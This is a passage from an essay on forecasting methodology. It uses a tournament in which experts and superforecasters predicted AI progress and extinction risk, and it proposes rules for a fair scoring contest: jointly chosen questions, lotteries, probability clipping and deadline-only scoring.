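This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because scores from 38 partly related questions are a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Suppose lasting skill accounted for only a quarter of the variation in scores. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would then appear as 0.15, and with 169 people, a correlation of that size would fail the usual test of statistical significance about half the time. Short-run skill may therefore matter for long-run questions, but we can't use these scores to choose between the experts' 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters' 1%. The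 institute's research director gives both figures in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

A record on early questions should count for more when the distant forecast depends on the same judgement. The four AI results are a reason to give the experts more weight on when powerful AI will arrive. They are a much weaker reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of extinction, which also depend on what goals AI systems acquire and whether people can control them. Karger says the saddest finding for him from the institute's 2023 collaboration was how little support there was for the idea that short-run disagreements explain the long-run ones.

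Records can also go out of date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a later survey were about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on only one, the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Some respondents did not extend the existing trend, and many expected AI companies to be reluctant to report high scores. A group that misjudged AI in 2022 may have learnt from it, so a fair comparison needs new forecasts as well as the old results.

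The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would add 3.2 bits to the experts' score, while a no would add only 0.12 bits to the superforecasters'. But a yes would have much the same cause as the experts' earlier successes, so it would be worth less than 3.2 bits to anyone who had already counted those successes.

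### Choosing the questions together

Anyone who had picked the tournament's questions after seeing the results could have made either group look better by choosing questions about AI or about climate. Each side can gain a similar advantage in advance by choosing subjects it knows well. The two sides should therefore agree on the subjects, and on how many questions each subject will get, before anyone proposes a question.

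Each side then writes the same number of questions, and people outside the dispute write some too. *Long list of AI questions* is a ready source of questions. It words many of them so that a *resolution council*, a panel that judges the outcome, can settle them when no exact measure exists. Either side may ask for clearer wording, but neither may remove a question because it expects to do badly on it.

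Both sides privately forecast every question in the pool. A rule agreed earlier removes questions worth less than, say, 0.2 expected bits in either direction, and a lottery chooses the final set from the rest. Since neither side knows which questions will be chosen, it has little to gain from adding a few that favour it. If a side has several members, it should enter their median forecast. In the tournament, medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

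Before the forecasts are opened, a neutral person groups the questions by likely cause, such as grouping all the results that a better language model would improve. The two sides can update their forecasts within each group as results arrive. If that is too much work, they can average the bits across a group's questions and count the group as one question. This discounts the group's evidence heavily, but it prevents one breakthrough from deciding the whole contest.

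A single very low forecast can also outweigh all the other results combined. If one side gives an event a 20% chance and the other gives it 0.1%, the event happening counts for 7.6 bits in the first side's favor, more than the tournament's four AI results together. Treating every forecast below 2% as 2% reduces this to 3.3 bits. Forecasts above 98% should likewise be treated as 98%, and both sides should accept these limits before entering any forecasts.

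The trend-extending rule is worth entering as a third competitor, with a probability for every question. If it beats both sides, the side that wins the dispute may only have been less wrong than the other, like the forecaster who always said 60%.

The two sides should also score a question only when its deadline has passed, even if the answer comes sooner. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can be answered yes in 2027, but it can't be answered no until the deadline. A running total would therefore favour whichever side expects more to happen.
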